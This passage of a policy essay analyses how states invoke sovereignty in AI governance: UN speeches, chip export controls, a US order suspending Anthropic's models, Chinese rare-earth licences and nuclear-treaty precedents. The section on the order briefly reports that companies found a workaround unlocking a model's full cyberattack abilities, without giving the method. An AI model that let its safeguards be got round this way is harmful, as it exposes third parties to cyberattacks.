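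The United States also wants Emirati investment and help against Iran, so it would hesitate to punish the UAE over a training run that had not yet harmed anyone. It has given Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, an approval with no expiry date, and withdrawing it would mean a public quarrel with an ally. China is a possible alternative supplier. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that China has built the world's fastest supercomputer using only Chinese chips. That does not prove China could also supply enough chips for a campus in Abu Dhabi, but the closer it comes to doing so, the weaker an American threat becomes.

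A supplier will use its leverage only for rules it wants. The United States currently wants to keep its chips away from its adversaries, and it rejects global governance of AI. Even if it decided to impose the limit on the Gulf states alone, this would leave a large gap, because American companies may fill data centres in the UAE without a licence for each shipment. G42 could keep to the limit while OpenAI trained a larger model in the same country. If the United States accepted the limit for its own companies too, it might have little need to threaten the UAE, which has been asking for common rules since 2023.

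## Do countries without frontier AI use sovereignty to resist limits or to demand them?

Most governments can neither build frontier AI nor pay for a five-gigawatt campus to host it, but many now raise it at the United Nations. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate of September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations in 2022. Some governments without frontier AI invoke sovereignty to oppose limits that would slow them down, while others invoke it to call for common rules soon.

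Countries without frontier AI can use sovereignty either to resist limits or to demand them, because they have reason to fear both rules written abroad and systems built abroad. A government that worries more about foreign rules will resist global limits, and one that worries more about foreign systems will demand them. Even if such a country refuses international rules, companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou will still make decisions that affect it.

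### Nigeria and Argentina

Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering a statement for President Bola Tinubu, told the Assembly on 24 September, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) interprets this as resistance to an approach that puts risk first. Shettima acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but also listed what it could do for healthcare, education and agriculture.

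The phrase "our technological future" suggests the freedom to develop. But paranoia means exaggerated fear, so the sentence is a judgement about the evidence, and it gives Nigeria no reason to object to a limit on a danger that turned out to be real. Shettima's examples are not arguments against a limit on frontier AI in particular either, because a clinic in Kano would keep every model it uses today if governments capped the largest training runs.

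The clinic would miss out on better models that might have come next year, though, and for a poor country that could be a serious loss. The World Bank has said that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report. The Bank says they must first close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. Those gaps hold Nigeria back however fast the frontier moves. The International Monetary Fund expects far less, estimating that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right conditions. If the lower figure is more accurate, Nigeria would lose little by waiting a year for a safer model.

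President Javier Milei of Argentina, a libertarian, told the Assembly on 23 September that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He said Argentina would therefore not regulate preemptively, and would offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents. His argument defends the freedom of companies and inventors, and it applies to regulation by Argentina as much as to regulation by the UN.

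Argentina made an argument closer to sovereignty in the Assembly's economic committee in 2025. Its delegate dissociated the country from every paragraph at odds with its foreign policy and said the UN's central mission was international peace and security, according to a United Nations transcript. The American delegate made much the same argument against the Scientific Panel. Both arguments are open to the reply that AI can threaten peace too.

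When one country limits AI companies' liability, people in other countries can also be left with the losses. Suppose a company in Buenos Aires runs an AI agent that shuts down a hospital network in Uruguay. If Argentine law caps what the company must pay, the hospital network bears the rest of the loss under a rule that no Uruguayan voted for. Uruguay could then invoke its own sovereignty to object to the cap.

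### Rules that every state can shape

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, turned this kind of complaint into a claim that every state should have an equal say. She told the Assembly on 24 September that AI will affect every state, so there must be "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". India had argued for influence in proportion to the number of people affected, whereas Mottley's principle gives Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, the same standing as India.

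Mottley asked only for an *opportunity* to shape the rules. A government has had that opportunity even if it refuses to attend the negotiation, or attends and fails to get its way. On this principle, the United States could not call a limit illegitimate merely because it had stayed away from the talks, although a treaty it had not joined would still not bind it.

Barbados can easily support a ceiling on frontier AI, because it is not going to train a frontier model and would lose almost nothing. Nigeria would lose little more, at least in projects of its own. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain why Barbados asked for rules and Nigeria warned against paranoia.

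Many governments have good reason to feel left out. In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI compared membership of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them, while 68 belonged to some and only seven to all. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) connects the figure of 118 with the present disputes. The count predates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Nearly 170 states attended the Dialogue's first meeting, which weakens the complaint about exclusion from discussion but not the one about exclusion from decisions, because neither body can make binding ones.

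The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council on 23 September that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had no adequate part in creating, or be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". The first is a demand to help shape global limits and the second is a demand for a share of the industry, so a treaty could satisfy one without addressing the other.

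South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the Assembly that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for developing and deploying AI. He linked this to Africa's critical minerals and to processing more of them on the continent. Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to minerals, including cobalt. Mottley's principle would apply even to a country without minerals, but minerals give a government something to bargain with. They would not help Barbados, but they might get African states into a negotiation that the legal equality of states has not opened to them.

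President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye made the most concrete proposal, a UN convention on AI, and called a common legal framework "long overdue". Like any treaty, a convention could contain a binding limit without overriding anyone's sovereignty. But Erdoğan's proposal leaves the content of the rules open, so the convention could equally address deepfakes or cap training runs.

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil sees the threat as coming mainly from companies. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he accused a handful of them of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. If companies are already making decisions that belong to governments, an international rule that restrains companies returns some authority to governments. Bengio gave the Security Council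 a similar warning about companies a year earlier.

### Pakistan's condition

Pakistan took a position between the two groups. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, such as Amodei's appeal to companies to improve their models more slowly. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" that lets a few countries or companies control access to the technology.

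The reasoning behind the warning is probably something like this:

1. To slow frontier AI down, somebody must decide which systems are too dangerous, who may build them and who may use them.
2. The governments and companies that already have such systems know most about them, so they will probably make these decisions.
3. They also gain from keeping competitors out.
4. So a slowdown meant to reduce danger may end up protecting their lead, even if nobody planned it that way.

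This argument supports attaching a condition to any slowdown, but it doesn't weaken the case for slowing down. The second step is hard to dispute. The third applies more to competitors than to customers, since an AI company makes money by selling access widely. But a government may restrict customers for its own reasons, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. It did so without any international limit, so Pakistan cannot avoid gatekeepers by refusing to accept such a limit. Pakistan might even do better under an agreed limit, if the agreement restricted what the gatekeepers could do.

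A limit that slows the leading AI developer and applies equally to everyone can still preserve the leader's advantage, depending on what it measures. Suppose the leading American company trains its models with 100 times as much computing power as the best laboratory in Pakistan. If a treaty let every developer double its computing power once a year, and both did, the company would still be 100 times ahead after ten years. If the treaty instead fixed a ceiling at the company's present level, a laboratory that doubled its computing power every year would reach it in just under seven years.

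Letting other countries catch up would raise the total risk. If three developers work at the ceiling, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 0.3 per cent a year. With 30 such developers it is about 3 per cent. To keep the total at 0.3 per cent, governments would have to set the ceiling low enough to make each programme ten times safer, and the leaders would have to give up systems they already had. Someone in Washington could reasonably argue that keeping the number of developers small would achieve the same safety with less sacrifice, which is the best case for gatekeeping and one that Pakistan would have to answer.

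One answer is to let countries use powerful systems without handing over the systems themselves. A bank in Lahore that wants to find holes in its software needs a model's answers but doesn't need to own the model. But a supplier can cut off a customer overnight, so countries would need a promise of access that the supplier could not withdraw alone. The treaty could list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as evidence of weapons work, and let a refused country appeal to a body that its own government had helped set up.

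To meet Dar's objection, a limit would therefore have to restrain the leading developers from its first day and set a ceiling that latecomers could reach. Its tests would have to be public, and states without frontier AI would need a vote on how to apply them. Below the ceiling, countries would need some assurance of supply. None of this requires an exemption for Pakistan, and an exemption would defeat the limit's purpose if Pakistan later became able to build a dangerous system.

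Pakistan's earlier statements suggest that its use of "gatekeeping" is more than an excuse to oppose limits, though any government that is behind could use the word that way. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly" and that applications without meaningful human control "should be prohibited", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025). He thus asked for wider access and a ban in the same speech, a year before Dar did much the same for pacing. However, Asif was mainly concerned with military uses, and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not limit how capable a general-purpose model could become.

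### The Finland–Norway call

On 21 September 2026, two days before Dar spoke, Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported it at launch. Mills reports that the signatories affirmed that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked for mandatory testing of frontier systems before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. They also wanted governments to explore a new international institution, possibly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes.

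The United States, China and Britain did not sign. Mills concludes that an institution without the three leading AI developers would have limited practical effect. That is right about preventing a catastrophe, since a dangerous model can harm Norwegians without being sold in Norway. But the signatories do have some power, because each can refuse to let untested models into its market. Companies that wanted those customers would have to submit to the tests whether or not their own government had signed. The signatories would then be using exclusive authority to regulate, which American officials invoke against global rules, to create something close to a global rule.

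The call meets part of Pakistan's condition, because mandatory testing falls first on the companies that build frontier systems and so restrains the leaders. Whether it creates new gatekeepers depends on who evaluates the models and what happens to one that fails, and the call does not settle which institution would be responsible. Britain wants a single set of global principles and will pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027. Most of the 118 states have no seat of their own in the G20, which is what Mottley objected to.

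### Russia's resolution and "digital sovereignty"

In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, where all members discuss economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution that, by Russia's account, called for strengthening "digital sovereignty". Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

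Russia's draft resolution has 13 paragraphs and leaves out military AI, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026). It supports the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and gives the UN the central coordinating role in the global discussion of AI. In the summary by the legal news agency RAPSI, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), digital sovereignty is listed as a need alongside technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity and closing the digital divide. In this list it seems to mean capacity, which a country can build gradually with chips and training, rather than legal sovereignty, which Burkina Faso already has as fully as Russia. Neither account describes a provision that limits AI or rules out limits.

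Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" to dictate their digital future, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). He accused Western governments of using pretexts to avoid commitments on sharing technology and helping poorer countries.

The opponents gave other reasons. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It probably meant open-source AI, since RAPSI reports that Russia had faced complaints during the negotiations about giving open-source AI too much attention. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. These reasons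 are plausible because most of these countries had welcomed the two UN bodies that the draft was about, although such reasons can hide a dislike of the content, as Chumakov suspected.

The vote does not reliably show which countries would accept a limit on frontier AI. Norway, which had just launched the call for mandatory testing, voted against, as did the United States, which wants no such limit. Russia was on the other side of the vote, but a year earlier it had joined the United States, Israel, Burundi and North Korea in voting against a UN resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

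The developing countries also did not vote as a bloc. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so over 50 of them cannot have voted for the draft. Paraguay opposed it. Mexico, which is not in the Group, voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. This is a practical version of the claim to an equal say, because a government that cannot afford to send experts to New York gains little from being invited.

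### Claims and positions

The table covers only a few speeches that journalists or UN officials singled out. Jahangir and Hendrix quote eleven of the 128 governments that raised AI in the Assembly, and a government that gave AI one unremarkable sentence is less likely to appear. A speech is also weaker evidence than a vote on a treaty, and none of these governments has had to cast such a vote yet.

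| State or group | Main claim | Stance on binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Freedom to develop | Resists rules based on fear; position on a frontier limit unclear |
| Argentina | Freedom for companies and inventors | Against preemptive regulation |
| Pakistan | Claim against obstruction | Open to pacing if it does not create gatekeepers |
| Barbados | Equal say | Wants common rules that every state can help shape |
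| South Africa | Equal say | Wants an African part in the rules; how binding they should be is unclear |
| Türkiye | None of the five | Wants a UN convention; content open |
| Group of 77 (2025) | Equal say and assistance | Unclear |

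## Do governments allow others the freedom they claim for themselves?

A state that says it needs AI for its economy is stating a national interest, and it can obstruct every other country's AI development without contradicting itself. If it says that *every* country has a right to develop AI, it commits itself to not obstructing others, whether or not it meant to.

That constraint is stricter for some claims than for others. A state that grants everyone the freedom to develop AI can still refuse to sell them chips, but one that grants everyone a claim against obstruction cannot. A state that claims exclusive authority to regulate AI must keep its own rules out of other countries. The United States mostly claims the freedom and the authority, while China puts more weight on the claim against obstruction, which is harder to extend consistently to others.

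### How American chip controls work

A company may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to send an advanced AI chip abroad, depending on the chip's performance, its destination and who will use it. Officials normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial", but an applicant has a real chance under "case-by-case" review. The rules still apply after the sale, as in the UAE, and they cover many chips made in foreign factories, on the ground that the factories use American software or equipment.

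The United States has been tightening controls on advanced chip exports to China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022 it began requiring licences for the best AI chips, and a year later it closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell China slightly weaker versions. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to most of the world. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, the Commerce Department admitted in May 2026 that this had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year.

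The administration then loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25 per cent fee, the law firm Pillsbury reports. The following month the department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says the sales would strengthen national security. But a fee does not make a chip less useful to an army, so the administration was evidently also treating access as something to sell.

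In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls again. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, which had been able to rent chips they could not import. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them. Many sales to companies with American headquarters are exempt. An American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur may therefore be able to buy chips without a licence when its Malaysian competitor needs one.

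### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the order gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the software flaws found that way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

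US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the export control order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The administration also blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyberattack abilities. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have been aimed more at Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", than at foreign users.

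Barring people by nationality makes sense against espionage but is an odd response to weak safeguards. A criminal in Ohio could have used the same workaround as one in Minsk, but the order did not require Anthropic to cut off the one in Ohio. The order was also very broad for a measure against China and Russia. China already blocks the most capable Western models, The News International notes, so the ordinary users who lost access were mostly Americans and people in friendly countries.

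Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sees a factual basis for the Commerce Department's worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had also long held that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the licensing order.

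European governments found they had little influence. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU had to negotiate with the White House for access to a private company's product, and French leaders called for more support for the French AI developer Mistral. President Emmanuel Macron told the G7 that the order was a "wake-up call" about the dangers of AI but that the American reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist", the Grenada Chronicle reported.

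Macron's own solution also limited access. He explored ways to release the best models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). This would help France much sooner than Nigeria. Modi asked for access for "democratic nations" at the same summit, so both leaders objected less to the existence of a restricted group than to being outside it.

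On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, as conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department kept the option of restoring the restrictions, a power some European lawmakers called a "kill switch".

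### Can a country be sovereign with someone else's technology?

The American AI Exports Program, which Kratsios had promoted in New Delhi as a route to "real AI sovereignty", sells packages that can include everything from chips to applications. Under its National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department adds a partner country's leading AI companies to the package, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Treasury also set up a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose packages. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes the resulting policy as having two tracks, one tightening access to advanced chips and the other exporting complete American systems.

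The executive order behind the program aims for worldwide adoption of American standards and governance models as well as technologies, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That aim is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's principle that AI governance "must be local". A buyer agrees to the standards when it signs, which makes them legitimate, but a country that agreed to the same standards in a treaty would at least have had a chance to help write them.

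Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on AI supply chains, offers its members a little more influence. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025. By August 2026, its declaration had 25 signatories and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The American administration, which rejects global governance of AI, has thus persuaded dozens of countries to agree on how strictly to regulate it, though only in a political statement.

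The partners have very few obligations to each other. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, so a member that loses its supply can object only that the others did not try hard enough. They also acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their respective policies on sensitive technologies, which helps Washington apply its export controls. Bean defends the partnership in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but reports criticism that it is non-binding and centred on the United States.

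Events in 2026 support the critics. The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), while Europeans were still cut off from Anthropic's best models. Britain was not exempt, even though it was a founding member. On 15 November ten members, including Singapore, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), it sets up five working groups but creates no treaty obligations. The next day the Commerce Department filed the rule that requires licences for chips going to Singapore.

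None of this made Britain or Singapore less sovereign in law, but a country's practical independence depends on what its supplier can take back and how fast. Chips already delivered are fairly safe, as in the Gulf, but a country that only buys access to a model in an American data centre can lose it within hours. The White House promises that buyers can keep sensitive data inside their borders, but a hospital that loses access to its model would still have to find another.

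Self-sufficiency is not a realistic alternative for most countries. Even the United States depends on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Europe could in principle use ASML to bargain for reliable access to American models. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe bargains weakly because it has no cohesive industrial policy for semiconductors.

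### What China withholds

China has a near-monopoly of its own in refining rare earths, the metals used in the strong magnets in electric motors, hard drives and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, and some car factories in Europe and Japan halted production for lack of magnets.

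China's commerce ministry went further in Announcement No. 61 of 9 October 2025. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods from their own countries if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Officials would decide case by case on exports for use in advanced chips or in research on AI with potential military uses. The method closely resembles the American rules on foreign-made chips. China suspended the announcement for a year that November, as part of a truce with the United States.

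China also restricts what its AI companies can sell and, reportedly, where their people can travel. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which let it block any sale of TikTok that included the algorithm. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese export rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

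Some of this is compatible with what China's diplomats say. China can block American chatbots at home, for example, because a right to choose AI products includes a right to refuse them. The rare earth licences are much harder to reconcile with its position. In its July 2026 position paper, as Tao and Sun summarise it, China said that countries should not engage in "technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements" and that none should have to take sides. If withholding chips obstructs a country's AI development, then withholding magnets for chipmaking machines does too.

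The United States has a similar problem. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, complained that opponents were turning AI supply chains into weapons and that "dependency is being used as a leash", according to a transcript from the Hudson Institute. In February 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that allies faced economic blackmail that forced them "to choose between their sovereignty and their prosperity", as quoted in ANI's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). A Chinese diplomat could have made this claim against obstruction in almost the same words. Both governments make it when they are buying from others, but don't apply it to what they sell.

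### Which defence holds?

Both governments say they are protecting national security. The main treaty on trade in goods, the GATT, lets a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an "emergency in international relations". When China challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, the United States replied that the organisation was not the place to settle questions of national security. But if each government alone decides what its security requires, China can use the same defence for rare earths, and a right against obstruction protects nobody. The defence is much stronger when a government names a specific danger and restricts only what contributes to it. It would then cover a refusal to sell chips to a weapons laboratory, but not the June order, which applied to a British bank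 as well as Russian military intelligence.

The United States has a stronger defence, which is that withholding its own goods is different from forbidding another country to develop AI. American law does not make it an offence for China to build AI with Chinese chips, so refusing to sell it American ones is consistent with its freedom to develop. China cannot consistently make the same argument about its metals, because it has spent three years arguing that such refusals violate other countries' rights.

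But this defence covers only what the seller still owns. It does not obviously cover a chip that a Malaysian company has already bought and wants to pass to another Malaysian company. Buyers who knew the conditions of sale, as the UAE did, can fairly be said to have accepted the restriction, but a rule issued in November can also apply to chips sold in June. The defence also does not cover a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan, even if the factory uses some American equipment. In both cases the United States is making rules for AI hardware in someone else's territory, which it says no outsider may do to Americans. China's 0.1 per cent rule had the same defect.

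Retaliation is mainly a Chinese defence. International law allows a wronged state to suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, in proportion to the injury, until the wrong stops. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States, one day after Washington had widened its chip controls. If those controls were wrongful, which the United States denies, the ban fits this rule fairly well. The licences China introduced in April 2025 fit less well, because they also applied to countries that had withheld nothing from China. China described its controls as lawful and non-discriminatory, and said it would approve civilian uses, but a restriction that applies equally to every country is hard to justify as retaliation against one.

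The American position is therefore consistent when the United States refuses to export chips, but not when it regulates them inside other countries while claiming exclusive authority at home. China is less consistent on the claim it has pressed hardest, because its rare-earth licences obstruct countries that did nothing to provoke them. It could resolve this by exempting those countries, or by admitting that any supplier may withhold goods for security reasons, though that admission would undermine most of its case against American chip controls.

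### Limits that suppliers already set

Countries that refuse a global limit on AI still face limits. An AI company in Jakarta can import only as many chips as the US Commerce Department allows, under a cap set without Indonesia's consent. Europeans lost access to the most capable public models for almost three weeks. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, says that AI governance "cannot be defined and limited by a few countries". This is wrong as a description of chip supply, which a few countries do limit.

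Like a global risk limit, these supplier controls restrict AI development, but they sort countries by their relations with the supplier rather than by the danger of what they build. The chip rules hold back a laboratory in Shanghai but do not limit one in San Francisco, even if the second is closer to building something uncontrollable. The controls may still reduce risk, but they cannot cap the total because the supplier's own companies are free to continue.

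The Trump administration has also been willing to restrict frontier AI. It kept two models from foreign users, and Sobhan reports that it got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On the day the controls on Anthropic ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The dispute is therefore partly about who sets the restrictions and on what evidence.

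A foreign government could make the same complaint that Anthropic made about the June order. The company accepted that the US government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggested that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that make a model a concern, so that developers would know the threshold. Britain or Indonesia could then also use the published criteria to check whether a refusal had anything to do with danger. The United States would lose some of its discretion, including the freedom to loosen a control for a 25 per cent fee. It therefore has a reason to prefer supplier controls to an agreed limit, even where both would restrict the same model.

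## How have earlier treaties combined a right to develop with a binding limit?

Governments have negotiated treaties on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate that set common rules while promising poorer countries that they could still develop. How well these rules worked depended largely on whether anyone could check compliance, whether countries could give up the dangerous activity without losing the useful one, and what latecomers got in return.

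### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

In return, the other members got two promises. In Article VI, all members, including the five, undertake to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Article IV protects members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, according to the text in the UN disarmament office's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The same sentence requires members to act "in conformity with Articles I and II", so the right does not cover a weapons programme.

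Goodman (2026) argues in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* that states already had the right to use nuclear energy peacefully as sovereigns, and that the NPT neither granted nor enlarged it. In Hohfeld's terms, they kept their liberty to use nuclear energy and gave up their liberty to build bombs.

Article IV also gives members a weak claim to assistance. Members undertake to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment and information. Several countries wanted the treaty to spell out rights to fuel technology and duties to supply fuel, but their amendments failed. According to Goodman, a former State Department official, the United States made clear during the negotiations that the clause would not override export controls. The main suppliers have since restricted exports more than the treaty requires. The NPT therefore gives its members little of the protection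 against obstruction that China wants for AI.

Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states. The duty covers all peaceful nuclear activities on a member's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere". Similar wording in an AI treaty would close the gap that Saudi data embassies could open.

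The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. American security guarantees to allies account for part of that restraint, so it cannot all be attributed to the treaty. The peaceful use of nuclear power has spread from six countries in 1968 to more than 30 now. The IAEA's annual spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million to $156 million in 2024, which is still less than a tenth of the cost of a large reactor.

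### India's objection to permanent classes

India never joined the NPT. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, explained why in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), a few months after India tested five nuclear devices. He complained that the treaty "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots". India had first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cut-off for nuclear-weapon states, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and Singh thought this made permanent the privilege of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The other members cannot remove that privilege by vote, because any amendment needs the approval of all five.

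Singh asked why nuclear deterrence would not work in India if it worked in the West. This is a good question for governments that rely on nuclear weapons and tell others to do without them. But Singh offered two remedies, universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, which have opposite effects on the danger. India chose equal security when it tested, and Pakistan began its own tests fifteen days after India's last one. An objection to unequal treatment therefore does not settle whether to extend a limit to the states exempt from it or lift it for everyone else. India had accepted universal disarmament for chemical weapons, and Singh pointed out that it had done the same for biological ones.

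An AI treaty with a similar cut-off date would create the kind of gatekeepers that Pakistan fears. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected an earlier nuclear plan, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same work suggests that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If so, the treaty's unequal terms succeeded because the strongest states shared an interest in them.

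The resentment has lasted. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft at the May 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told them it was wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

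### Does Article IV cover Iran's uranium enrichment?

Peaceful and military uses of nuclear energy are hardest to separate in uranium enrichment. The centrifuges that make fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb if the operator keeps enriching. Iran says its right under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty includes enrichment, and the United States has insisted that Iran stop.

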